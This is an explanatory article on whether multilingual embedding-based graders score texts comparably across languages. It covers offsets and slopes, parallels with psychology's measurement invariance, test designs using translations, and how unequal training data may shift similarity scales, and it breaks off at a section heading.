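# Whether multilingual embedding models grade text comparably across languages and scripts

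## How embedding models grade text, and what comparable scores would require

An embedding model turns a word or a longer text into a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Search engines use embeddings to match documents to queries. Researchers and companies also use them to grade student answers, machine translations and creative responses, scoring each by how close its vector is to the vectors of other texts. An embedding-based grader is any automatic scorer that works this way, with or without further training on human ratings. Many embedding models cover a hundred languages or more, so one grader can score answers in German, Hindi and Japanese. It is less clear whether a score of 0.80 represents the same quality in all three.

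### From text to vector

Embedding models rely on the tendency of words with similar meanings to appear in similar contexts. *A Survey of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models* (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, 2017) describes the most popular early method, skip-gram, which trains a small network to predict the words around a given word. Words with the same typical neighbours end up with similar vectors. If researchers train such a network on each language separately, the vectors for "dog" and "Hund" have no fixed relation to each other. Putting both languages in one shared space requires data that connect them, such as bilingual word lists or aligned sentences. The survey cites evidence that the choice of these data matters more than the design of the model.

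Current models embed whole passages and learn many languages at once. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026), a report from IBM Research, describes a typical recipe. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary (262,152 entries in IBM's larger model). On Wikipedia text, this tokenizer averages 1.60 tokens per English word and 3.02 per Telugu word. A neural network then gives every token a vector that reflects its context. The network learns to do this by predicting tokens hidden from it in the training text, which runs to 2.5 trillion tokens in the first stage alone.

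Training a model to fill gaps is not enough to make distances between whole texts useful. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) averaged the token vectors of BERT, a gap-filling model from Google, to get one vector per sentence. They then compared the similarities between these vectors with human ratings of sentence pairs. The rank correlation averaged 0.55 over seven datasets, below the 0.61 achieved with much simpler word vectors. Further training on sentence pairs raised BERT's average to about 0.75.

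Most embedding models therefore go through a second phase, contrastive training, which uses pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and the passage that answers it. Training moves the vectors of each pair closer together and away from those of the other texts in the batch. IBM's pairs include parallel texts, which have the same meaning in different languages, so a sentence and its translation end up with closer vectors. The network was trained on text in more than 200 languages, but only 52 of them had such pairs of their own.

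Training minimises a contrastive loss, which compares the similarity of the matching pair with the similarities of the mismatched pairs. Adding the same amount to all of these similarities leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore teaches a model which of two texts is closer to a given text, but barely constrains the general level of its similarities.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

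cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared numbers. If a reference answer has the vector (3, 4) and a student's answer has (4, 3), the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. An answer at (4, −3) would score (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) would leave the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine doesn't depend on length. Real vectors have more numbers (768 in the larger IBM model), but the arithmetic is the same.

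In principle, cosine scores run from −1 to 1, with unrelated texts near 0, but models use only part of that range. Tacheny (2026) explains in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* that trained models crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts get a large positive cosine, the size of which depends on the model.

### Three kinds of grader

The simplest grader computes one vector per text and reports the cosine between the two vectors. Reimers and Gurevych made this practical by cutting the time needed to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences from about 65 hours with BERT to about five seconds with their single-vector version. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a developer tool that the company is phasing out, describes a grader that embeds an answer and a reference answer, computes the cosine and compares it with a pass threshold. The template has one field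 for the threshold and none for the language.

Token-matching graders keep a separate vector for every token. They match each answer token to the most similar reference token, and each reference token to the most similar answer token, then average the cosines of these pairs. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known example.

Trained metrics add a layer fitted to human quality ratings. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), developed for machine translation, embeds the source, the translation and a reference translation, and a small network predicts the human rating from the three vectors. The design does not guarantee a common scale for all languages, although the output looks like one because it is an estimated rating instead of a similarity.

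### Validity, slope and offset

For all of these graders, a simple equation describes how scores in one language relate to quality:

score = intercept + slope × quality + error

The slope is how much the score changes when quality changes by one step. The offset between two languages is the difference between the scores of equally good texts in each. Comparable scores depend on both, and also on the most familiar requirement, that better texts within a language get higher scores. A grader's validity within a language is how well its scores agree with human ratings in that language.

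Scores can have one of these properties while falling far short of another, as in this toy example. Texts of three quality levels receive the following scores in languages A and B.

| Quality level | Score in A | Score in B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (poor) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 (fair) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 3 (good) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The ranking is perfect in both languages, and the scores lie on a straight line, so every common correlation coefficient equals 1 in each. Yet each step in quality raises the score by 0.10 in A and only 0.05 in B, and a poor text in B scores as high as a fair one in A. Because the slopes differ, the offset between the languages also varies, shrinking from 0.10 for poor texts to zero for good ones. A tester who used only good texts would get 0.80 in both languages and miss the problem.

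### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem long ago with translated questionnaires. Scores from two versions of a test are comparable only if the test measures the same thing in both, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard levels of invariance. Its equation has the same form as the one above, with a person's answer to a question equal to an intercept, plus a loading times the underlying trait, plus an error.

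The weakest level, configural invariance, requires only that the same questions measure the trait in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that one more unit of the trait changes the answers by the same amount in every group. For a grader, this means equal slopes. Researchers can then compare how the trait relates to other variables across groups, but comparing averages requires scalar invariance. This adds equal intercepts, which for a grader means no offset. Sortheix and Weber (2023) explain in *Comparability and reliability of the positive and negative affect scales* that without scalar invariance, all of a group's scores may be biased upward or downward by the same amount, and researchers cannot tell this bias from a real difference.

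A test can work well in each language and still fail at this last level. Cañete-Massé, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement invariance and cross-linguistic validation of the PSS-4 in university context*, gave a four-question stress scale to 2,870 students and staff in Barcelona. Reliability (Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as answers to the questions correlate more strongly) was 0.81 in Spanish, 0.82 in Catalan and 0.72 in English. Metric invariance held across the languages, but scalar invariance did not. The link between stress and sleep can therefore be compared across the language groups, but a gap in average stress between Catalan and Spanish respondents could come from the wording. The evidence on English is weaker because that group had only 123 people.

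Exact invariance is rare in survey data, and requiring it may be too strict. Zercher and colleagues tested three questions on values in 15 countries over six survey rounds, 90 groups in all. Averages could be compared among 37 groups under the exact test, and among 73 under a newer test that tolerates small deviations. Tolerating small deviations seems reasonable for graders too, since an offset of 0.01 does little harm if the quality differences of interest move the score by 0.10.

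Researchers have begun to apply the concept to language models. *Lost in Translation* (2026), for example, applies simple checks of this kind to bias scores in several languages. Graders are harder to check because they usually return a single number. Psychologists can estimate loadings and intercepts from the pattern of answers to a questionnaire's several questions, but a grader's slope and offset can only be estimated by comparing its scores with an outside measure of quality, which must itself be comparable across languages. Ordinary human ratings may not be, since German raters could be stricter than Japanese ones. MQM, a human translation-quality score, reduces this risk by deducting fixed points for each error according to its type and severity.

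### Why high correlations do not settle the matter

Developers nearly always cite correlations as evidence that a grader works. Reimers and Gurevych report Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. Rei and colleagues count, separately for each language pair, how often their metric scores the better of two translations higher. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) traces how the yearly WMT competition for translation metrics moved from Pearson's correlation to pairwise accuracy, and then to a softer version that accounts for statistical significance. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of translation systems that a metric orders as human raters do.

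These are reasonable tests of validity within a language, but they cannot detect an offset or a difference in slope between languages when computed separately for each one. Adding 0.10 to every German score, or halving the distances between all German scores, would not change any of the results. Pooling the languages first helps less than one might expect. For the six scores in the toy example, it lowers Pearson's correlation with quality from 1 to 0.88, which most readers would still take as evidence of a good grader.

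Tacheny shows that embedding models can rank text about equally well and still give scores that aren't comparable, although the comparison is between models rather than languages. Six models ranked English sentence pairs with Spearman correlations between 0.813 and 0.864. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.763 for one model and 0.189 for another. A cut-off of 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of the pairs, depending on the model, while human raters put 24.5% of them at 0.8 or above. A high correlation doesn't rule out the same problem between two languages within one model.

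### Which use needs which demand

A teacher who ranks answers to one question in one language needs only validity. The level and spread of the scores don't matter, and high correlations with human ratings are the right evidence of validity.

Averaging scores over languages has stricter requirements. *XQ-MEval* (2026) points out that this practice, common in evaluating multilingual translation systems, implicitly assumes one scale for all languages. If every system translates into the same languages, a constant offset adds the same amount to each system's average and cancels out, but unequal slopes do not. In the toy example, a system that reaches level 3 in language A and level 1 in language B averages (0.80 + 0.70)/2 = 0.75. A second system that reaches level 2 in A and level 3 in B also averages 0.75, despite its higher average quality (2.5 against 2), because each level gained in A raises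 the score twice as much as a level gained in B. The offset also matters when systems cover different languages or when someone wants to know in which language a system performs worst.

Applying a single cut-off to all languages is the most demanding use of the scores, because it relies on their absolute values. With a cut-off of 0.75, a fair text passes in B and fails in A. Scores in the two languages need to agree only around the cut-off, and at 0.80 the toy grader would give the same results in both. But few users know in advance where on the scale the scores for their languages agree.

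*Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) uses such a cut-off to filter translated sentence pairs for training data. It keeps only pairs whose cosine under LaBSE, Google's multilingual sentence embedding model, reaches a threshold of 0.80 to 0.82, nearly the same for every language. *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports average LaBSE cosines between English sentences and their translations: 0.912 for French, 0.895 for German, 0.841 for Swahili, 0.828 for Hindi and 0.811 for Arabic. The paper treats the cosine as a "language-agnostic measure" of closeness in meaning. If that is right, the Arabic translations were worse on average than the French ones. But if LaBSE gives lower values to equally good Arabic translations, a cut-off of 0.80 would discard many good Arabic pairs and keep weak French ones. The averages,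 each over 100 pairs, fit either explanation.

*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) corrects for a possible offset when comparing how Wikipedia's language editions describe the same concepts. The researchers first measure the distance (1 minus the cosine) between editions on up to 30 concepts with little cultural content, and subtract this baseline before interpreting anything else. The baseline ranges from 0.107 for Persian and Indonesian to 0.389 for Hindi and Chinese, while concepts within one language pair typically vary by only about 0.07. It may include more than the model's offset, since a Hindi and a Chinese article on the same neutral topic can differ in length, detail and emphasis. Isolating the offset requires texts whose content is known to be the same.

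## Testing a grader with the same content in several languages

If a grader gives different scores to texts that express the same thing equally well in two languages, the difference must come from the grader. Researchers use parallel texts, unrelated texts, texts with inserted errors and human ratings to look for such differences.

### What each kind of test material reveals

A tester can take the cosine similarity between a sentence and its translation, which gives the ceiling for that language pair. But a grader that scores Hindi answers against a Hindi reference never compares text across languages. To test such a grader, the tester should translate both the answer and the reference into German and score the Hindi pair and the German pair separately. The difference between the two scores is the offset between the languages at that level of answer quality.

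The test should use the same texts in every language, because the ceiling also depends on the subject matter. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) used LaBSE to compare English texts with their Polish translations. The average cosine was 0.863 for texts on US politics and 0.896 for texts on French politics. This 0.033 gap within one language pair is about twice the gap between the French and German averages given earlier (0.912 and 0.895).

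A test that uses only good parallel texts can't measure a grader's slope or validity. In *Embedding Similarity Is Not Quality Estimation*, Zaikis, Biondo and colleagues tried to replace a trained translation metric with the cosine between Google's Gemini embeddings of the source and the translation. The cosines stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 even for poor translations, which still preserve most of the source's meaning. A grader like this could have no offset between two languages and still be nearly useless in both.

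Pairs of unrelated texts give the floor. The fairest way to build them is to shuffle a parallel collection identically in every language, so that each pair covers the same two topics in all of them. For English and Polish, *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* reports a floor of about 0.30 and an average of 0.889 for translations. The distance between floor and ceiling is a rough guide to slope. If scores run from 0.30 to 0.90 in one language and from 0.50 to 0.90 in another, the second has two thirds of the first's range. But exam answers are rarely unrelated to the reference, so most score in the upper part of the range, where the slope may be different.

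Inserting a known number of errors into good texts measures the slope more directly, as XQ-MEval does for translation metrics, but it is hard to make an error equally serious in every language. *ALEE Any Language Evaluation of Embeddings via English Centric Minimal Pairs* avoids this problem by changing only the English text. The method represents the meaning of an English sentence as a graph, changes the graph in a controlled way to create a second English sentence, and pairs both sentences with a translation of the original in the target language. A good model should place the translation closer to the original sentence. Since the English change is identical for all target languages, testers can compare how much the similarity drops in each. This works for comparisons between English and another language, but not for a grader that compares Hindi texts only with other Hindi texts.

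Human ratings are the only direct test of validity, because real answers have weaknesses that no tester thought to insert. *Partial Mobilization* (2023), a study of Russian media and Telegram channels, checked its embedding model against human labels of whether two texts were about the same topic. In English, about 85% of the pairs scoring above 0.7 were on the same topic. Reaching the same precision in Russian required a cut-off of 0.8. This difference may reflect an offset between the languages, but it could also arise if the Russian sample contained fewer related pairs, which would lower precision at any cut-off, even with an ideal grader.

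| Test material | Offset | Unequal slope | Poor validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good parallel texts | Yes, but only at high quality | No | No |
| Unrelated pairs, shuffled identically | Yes, but only at the floor | Roughly, if the ceiling is also known | No |
| Texts with inserted errors | Yes, at each error level | Yes | Only for the inserted kinds of error |
| Human ratings in each language | Only if raters share a scale | Only if raters share a scale | Yes |

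### A gap that changes with the embedding model

*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) shows how much these tests can change a conclusion. Four language models debated 71 motions in six languages, and Lai measured how often later speakers returned to earlier arguments. The score is the average of each argument's highest cosine similarity to any earlier argument in the same debate. Lai computed it with three multilingual embedding models. The table gives the difference from English, where positive values mean more repetition.

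| Embedding model | Arabic | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.018 | −0.010 | +0.047 |
| multilingual-E5-large | +0.039 | +0.026 | +0.027 | +0.021 | +0.053 |
| LaBSE | +0.029 | +0.058 | +0.065 | +0.083 | +0.047 |

Each row covers the same debates, yet four of the five languages appear less repetitive than English under one model and more repetitive under the other two. All 15 differences are statistically significant, so a researcher who used only one model would have reported its results with confidence. Within a language, the three models rank the debate turns similarly (correlations of 0.70 to 0.83), and their scores differ mainly in level.

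Only the Chinese gap has the same sign throughout, and Lai tested it further. Subtracting each language's floor reduced the gap to 0.015 with BGE-M3 and 0.034 with LaBSE, and reversed it to −0.008 with multilingual-E5-large. Lai then translated the Chinese debates on 30 motions into English and scored them again, and the gap with BGE-M3 fell from 0.047 to 0.009.

But translation may itself change how repetitive a text looks, so Lai also translated the English debates into another language and back. The translated Chinese debates were still 0.014 more repetitive than these back-translated English ones. Most of the original gap therefore came from the language of the text, and a smaller part seems to reflect what the models argued. Even that smaller part should be treated with caution, because the BGE-M3 cosine had a rank correlation of only 0.195 with annotators' labels on 200 pairs of arguments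 labelled for repetition.

### Why translations may not be equal

All of these designs except human ratings usually rely on translation. If the Hindi test texts are worse or looser than the German ones, the tester will blame the grader for a fault in the texts.

Even translators working into the same language differ considerably. *PaliBench* (2026) compares three English translations of 1,700 passages from Buddhist scriptures in Pali. For one pair of translators, the average cosine similarity was 0.891, but individual passages ranged from 0.503 to 0.994. The benchmark uses this disagreement as its baseline, treating a machine translation as unusual only if it differs from the human versions by more than they typically differ from one another.

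It also matters whether a text was translated directly or through another language. In *Are Language-Agnostic Sentence Representations actually Language-Agnostic?*, Chen and Augustinova (2021) examined LASER, an early sentence embedding model for 93 languages. They looked up each sentence's nearest neighbour in another version of the same text and counted an error whenever that neighbour was not the matching sentence. They used the published German and Chinese translations of 629 sentences from English TED talks, and paid professional translators to produce a second Chinese version from the German.

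Lookups of German sentences from this second Chinese version were wrong 2.4% of the time. Lookups between the two Chinese versions had error rates of 12.7% and 14.3%, the highest in the experiment for each version. The vectors reflected the translation's source more strongly than its language. The translators were told to stay close to the German, which probably enlarged the effect, and they sometimes kept the German punctuation. Still, a model that captured only meaning would have placed the two Chinese versions close together.

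The same paper shows how a single translation can mislead a tester. The researchers used LASER to look up the English originals of 356 sentences from each of two Polish translations of *Alice in Wonderland*. The error rate was 5.1% with one translation and 23.9% with the other. If they had tested only the second, they might have concluded that LASER handles Polish badly.

Machine translation can make languages look better aligned than they are. *Cross-lingual Comparison of Research Funding Projects with Multilingual Sentence-BERT* (2026) compared Japanese project descriptions with English ones. The average distance was 0.62 when the English was a machine translation and 0.71 when the researchers had written it themselves. Researchers writing in a second language may add, drop or rearrange content, while machine translation follows the source. Machine-translated test texts therefore probably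 give a higher ceiling on agreement between languages than naturally written bilingual texts would. A machine translation is also not a substitute for the original, since a Japanese description and its translation shared, on average, only 2.9 of their 10 nearest neighbours.

A collection of many translations does not guarantee equal material in each language either. *Targum* (2026) gathers translations of the New Testament and compares their chapters with a Qwen embedding model. The average cosine between translations into the same language is 0.943 for English and 0.965 for French and Italian. The English collection is larger and more varied in style, which lowers its average, so the difference of 0.022 does not by itself show that the model scores English lower.

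Some contrasts disappear in translation. *Lost in Translation*, the audit of bias scores mentioned earlier, used pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, often "he" or "she". Swahili has one pronoun for both, and Spanish often omits the pronoun, so 37 of the 2,534 translated pairs became identical. Other translations changed a cultural reference. For example, the name Ebony became the word for the wood. If a tester inserted an error by swapping "he" and "she", the Swahili translation would not contain it, and the tester would see a perfect score and wrongly conclude that the grader had missed the error.

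Length can change the slope. In the same audit, the models seemed to have weaker preferences in Hindi than in English because the Hindi sentences were longer and the score averaged over their tokens, which diluted a one-word difference. When the researcher added up the values instead, the preferences were about as strong as in English. A similar dilution could affect embedding models that average their token vectors.

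### How much comes from wording alone

*Lost in Translation* also controls for these problems in a way that embedding researchers could borrow. The audit measures whether language models assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, so its results do not describe embedding-based graders. It covers 362 English items, ten models and machine translations into seven languages. To measure how much scores change within one language, the researcher reworded every English item by translating it into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. A language model also rewrote 100 of the items.

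If a model's preferences carried over perfectly, its score for an item would predict its score for the translated item. The correlation between these scores was only 0.23, compared with 0.48 between scores for the original items and their machine rewordings in English. Changing the wording therefore accounts for much of the instability, and changing the language adds to it. Poor translation explains little of the rest, since the correlation rose only to 0.27 for translations that an AI judge considered fully faithful.

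Low correlations could also mean that scores are unreliable in the other languages. The researcher checked this by rewording translated items within Hindi and Spanish, and found correlations of 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish. But these rewordings changed the text less than the English ones did, and left 41% of the text fields unchanged. Smaller changes make the test easier to pass, so testers should report how much the rewording changed the text.

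The control also helps interpret differences in average scores. Rewording typically changed a model's average English score by 0.008. The average was 0.007 lower in Spanish than in English, which is no more than rewording produces, but 0.030 lower in Hindi, which is clearly more.

Researchers disagree about whether such differences cancel out over many texts. In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) studied measures of how well language models predict text, which also concern probabilities rather than embeddings. They compared about 2,000 English sentences with four German versions of each. Two versions were independent translations, and the other two reworded those translations as much as possible. For 47% to 52% of the sentences, depending on the measure and model, the English scored better than some German versions and worse than others.

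On average, all four German sets were easier to predict than the English one. The researchers then sorted the German versions of each sentence from easiest to hardest and regrouped them into new sets by rank. The average loss, where lower means easier to predict, was 5.89 for the easiest German set, 6.91 for English and 7.23 for the hardest German set. German therefore looked easier or harder than English depending on the wording, although the meaning was the same.

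*Apples to Apples?* (2026) replies that free paraphrases are a harsher test than a comparison of languages needs, and repeats the experiment with the two independent translations only. It also traces much of the instability to the choice of measure. A language model's surprisal for a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that text, added up over the tokens:

surprisal(text) = −Σ ln P(token | preceding tokens)

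Common measures such as perplexity are based on a sentence's total surprisal divided by its number of tokens. A sentence with a total surprisal of 60 therefore scores 3.0 per token if a tokenizer cuts it into 20 tokens and 2.0 if another cuts it into 30. Across 50 models in ten languages, perplexity had a correlation of −0.93 with the number of tokens. Total surprisal for parallel sentences had no significant correlation with the number of tokens, characters or bytes.

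The undivided sum also ranked English and German consistently. English scored lower than either German translation, even when the researchers picked the lower-scoring German version of each sentence. Perplexity gave different rankings depending on the translation. Rankings were unstable for samples of 1 to 100 sentences and stable from about 500.

The two papers conflict less than they first appear to. Sorting the versions by difficulty creates a worst case that no ordinary translator would produce, and the effect of random differences in wording shrinks when many texts are averaged. But a larger sample does not remove a systematic difference, such as Hindi texts that all follow English phrasing closely, and it does not help a student whose grade depends on one answer.

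Another approach compares the effect of translation with the effect of switching embedding models. *Is Textual Similarity Invariant under Machine Translation?* (2026), whose abstract appears in the newsletter Machine Translation Digest (2026), applies it to more than 2,800 party manifestos in 28 languages and their English translations by the EU's eTranslation service. The study measures how much the similarities between paragraphs in the original language differ from one embedding model to another, and uses this difference as the tolerance. Translation passes in a given language if the evidence shows that it changes the similarities by no more than the tolerance.

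Ten languages passed, four showed detectable distortion, and the results for the others were inconclusive. Allowing inconclusive results is a strength of the method, because a language cannot pass just because the sample was too small to reveal a difference. But the test tolerates more distortion where embedding models disagree a lot, which may be in the languages they handle worst. Like a correlation, it also misses a uniform shift in the similarities, so a pass does not justify using the same similarity cut-off before and after translation.

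### Controls for a sound comparison

A test of whether a grader treats German, Hindi and Japanese answers alike should use the same answers in all three languages, at several levels of quality. Some answers should be written originally in each language, so that no language has only translations. Native speakers need to check, using written criteria, that the translations preserve the meaning and the inserted errors. In *Lost in Translation*, a lenient first check by the AI judge accepted 188 of 210 translations (90%), while a stricter check of the full set accepted 69%. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) separate translation errors from faults in the English originals, which a check of the translations alone would miss.

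Each text should have two independent translations per language. The difference between their average scores indicates how large a gap can arise without any change of language, and an offset between languages should clearly exceed it. If the tester translates Hindi answers into German for a comparison, the German originals should also be translated into another language and back, as in Lai's control. Running the test with a second embedding model helps locate the cause of a gap. If the gap reverses with the second model, it does not come from the texts alone.

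The number of texts depends on the smallest offset that matters. The tester subtracts each text's score in one language from its score in the other and finds the standard deviation σ of these differences. For an 80% chance of detecting an offset of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of texts is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

In *Lost in Translation*, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.208, so detecting a shift of 0.02 would take about 850 items. With a standard deviation of 0.05, 49 items would be enough to detect the same shift, though estimating slopes or testing quality levels separately requires more. Adding a known shift to the data is a useful check on whether the analysis can find it. With about 360 items per language, the audit's procedure detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in 19%, so a finding of "no difference" would have been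 weak evidence against a small shift.

Finally, the tester needs human ratings in each language, ideally including some from raters who read more than one. If the same people rate the German and Hindi versions of an answer, the tester can estimate how much stricter one language's raters are than the other's before attributing the remaining difference to the grader.

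## How unequal training data changes the similarity scale

LaBSE, the Google model behind several of the cosines reported above, gives unrelated sentences an average similarity of 0.16 in one language pair and 0.38 in another. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) measured these floors and the matching ceilings in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, which compares how language models reason in different languages, because raw cosines would have mixed real differences with differences of scale. An obvious possible cause is the training data, which usually contain far more English than Hindi. This imbalance affects how well a model handles a language, but it is much less clear that it determines which language gets higher scores.

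### Measured floors and ceilings

Sun and colleagues had six language models solve the same problems in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, which make 21 language pairs. They estimated each language pair's floor by averaging the cosines of up to 10,000 pairs of sentences from solutions to different problems. To estimate the ceiling, they had a language model translate up to 500 sentences in each direction and took the 90th percentile of the cosines between the sentences and their translations, capped at 0.98. The table shows the results for solutions written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

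| Problems | Floors over the 21 pairs | Spread of floors | Ceilings over the 21 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no common-sense questions) | 0.157 to 0.381 | 0.224 | 0.912 to 0.968 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic multiple choice) | 0.187 to 0.331 | 0.144 | 0.960 to 0.980 |
| SciBench (scientific calculations) | 0.292 to 0.352 | 0.059 | 0.980 in every pair |

On the common-sense questions, unrelated sentences get a cosine of 0.38 in the pair with the highest floor. In the pair with the lowest floor, 0.38 is more than a quarter of the way to the ceiling, so sentences with that score probably share some meaning. The gap between the scores of unrelated and equivalent sentences also differs. It is at most 0.968 − 0.381 = 0.587 in the pair with the highest floor and at least 0.912 − 0.157 = 0.755 in the pair with the lowest, which is at least a quarter larger.

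The floors also depend on subject matter. On SciBench they differ by only 0.059, and even the lowest is 0.292. Scientific solutions in any language contain formulas, units and numbers, which probably make unrelated sentences look more alike and reduce the effect of language. A floor measured on everyday text may therefore be wrong for physics answers in the same two languages. All the SciBench ceilings reached the cap, which hides any differences above 0.98.

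The ceilings also depend slightly on the translator. When the researchers replaced Claude with a model from Mistral, no ceiling on StrategyQA moved by more than 0.013, well below the spread of 0.056. More importantly, all these values describe sentences in two different languages, so they do not apply to a grader that compares Hindi answers with a Hindi reference. The researchers rescaled the cosines of each pair using its own floor and ceiling, a method discussed in a later section.

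### The narrow cone

Similarity floors are above zero because the models' vectors lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, measured it on 1,202 sentences, about 400 each in Bangla, English and Hindi. The average cosine similarity between sentences was about 0.15 for two OpenAI models, 0.319 for Qwen3-Embedding, 0.574 for Google's Gemini model and 0.700 for Mistral's.

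If every vector has length 1, the average cosine over many texts almost equals the squared length of their mean vector. Mistral's average of 0.700 therefore implies a mean vector of length about 0.84, so its text vectors share a large common component. A lower average cosine does not necessarily mean a better model. Across the five models, average cosine did not correlate significantly with how well a simple classifier could identify a sentence's emotion from its vector, although five models are too few to rule out a connection.

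Before contrastive training, a model's embeddings can occupy such a narrow cone that their cosines are almost useless for grading. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, tested three models trained only to fill gaps in text. For each pair of 12 African languages, they took the average cosine between 1,012 sentences and their translations, then subtracted the average over all combinations of sentences. The difference averaged 0.035 in one model, 0.010 in another and 0.004 in the third, where a translation scored barely higher than a random sentence.

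Training on many languages may itself narrow the cone that embeddings occupy. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) reports that the token vectors of a sentence lie closer together in multilingual models than in equivalent monolingual models. Because it compares tokens within a sentence, this is only weak evidence about the similarity floor between whole texts.

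### How a language can get its own scale

A cone shared equally by all languages would raise every floor by the same amount. Unequal floors require something that differs by language. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, describe an idealised model that shows how this could work, although they built it for another purpose. Each vector consists of a meaning part of length 1 and a language part of length r, which is the same for all texts in a language. The two parts occupy separate dimensions, and the whole vector is then scaled back to length 1. The cosine between two texts is

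same language: cos = (m + r²) / (1 + r²)

different languages: cos = (m + r² × c) / (1 + r²)

where m is the cosine between the meaning parts and c is the cosine between the two language parts. The next table applies these formulas to three cases.

| Relation of the texts | Same language, r² = 0.25 | Same language, r² = 1 | Different languages, r² = 1, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (m = 0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
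| Partly related (m = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Same meaning (m = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A larger language part raises the floor within a language and flattens the slope, which equals 1 / (1 + r²). It also lowers the ceiling between languages, because even a perfect translation has a different language part from the original. Bafna and colleagues give every language the same r, so all languages in their model share one scale. If training produced a larger r for Hindi than for German, the German and Hindi scales would differ like the first two columns. A half-right answer would score 0.60 in German and 0.75 in Hindi, while a perfect answer would score 1.00 in both.

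Vectors from real models seem to contain something like a language component. Sadab and Sakhawat trained a simple classifier to identify a sentence's language from its vector. It was right more than 99.3% of the time with four of the five models, but only 59.7% with Gemini. Their Bangla, English and Hindi sentences came from different collections, so the classifier could also have used differences in topic and style.

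*What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) reports that many multilingual models favour documents in the language of the query when ranking search results. The preference is almost as strong in multilingual-E5 as in BM25, a traditional method that matches words and so can hardly find text in another language. The paper suggests that the training objective may be responsible. A grader built on such a model would mark down a correct Spanish answer if the reference answer were in English.

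Bafna and colleagues use the same idealised model to prove that the number of dimensions needed to keep meanings in order and translations close together grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 extra dimensions would be enough for 7,000 languages, and common embedding models have hundreds or thousands. If Hindi has a worse scale than English, the data and the training are therefore more likely causes than the common explanation, that a model covering many languages has too few dimensions for the small ones.

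### Unequal pretraining text and resampling

Few developers publish each language's exact share of their training data, but some recent papers do. *MrBERT* (2026) lists token counts for a multilingual encoder, the kind of network developers use to build embedding models. English accounts for 4.12 of its 6.11 trillion tokens, about 6,500 times as many as Irish. *mmBERT* (2025) gives language shares for each training phase of another encoder, and *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) gives them for the cross-lingual pairs used to train an embedding model.

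| Model | Data | English | Some other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrBERT | All pretraining text | 67.4% | Spanish 8.6%, German 2.9%, Irish 0.01% |
| mmBERT | First pretraining phase | 34.5% | Russian 5.8% |
| mmBERT | Final phase with all languages | 10.2% | Russian 2.6% |
| Conan-Embedding-v2 | About 1 million cross-lingual pairs | 25% | Chinese 12%, Japanese 6%, German 5%, Hindi 2% |

An embedding model trained on little Irish may not distinguish Irish topics well, so it gives unrelated texts similar vectors and scores weak answers too high. It may also fail to match differently worded answers that mean the same, and so score good answers too low. Both faults narrow the gap between the scores of weak and good answers. Because they push scores in opposite directions, a shortage of training data does not by itself imply that a language's scores are too high or too low.

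Developers reduce the imbalance by resampling, which means drawing text from small languages more often than their size would warrant. In the usual scheme, which mmBERT follows, a language with n tokens of available text gets a share of the training proportional to

n^a

where a lies between 0 and 1. With a = 1 the shares match the available text, and with a = 0 all languages get the same share. mmBERT uses 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in successive phases. If one language has 1,000 times as much text as another, these values reduce the ratio to about 126, 32 and 8. IBM's Granite model follows the same strategy, as *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* explains, and its final encoder stage covers more than 1,800 languages.

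Resampling repeats the text available in a small language but adds no new text. If the available Irish text covers only a few subjects, training on it eight times will not help the network separate answers about other subjects. The repetition could still help with grammar and common words, and so raise the scores of close matches while unrelated texts continue to score high. Published language shares are therefore a poor guide to the final scale unless the amount and variety of text behind them are also known.

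### Uneven contrastive pairs

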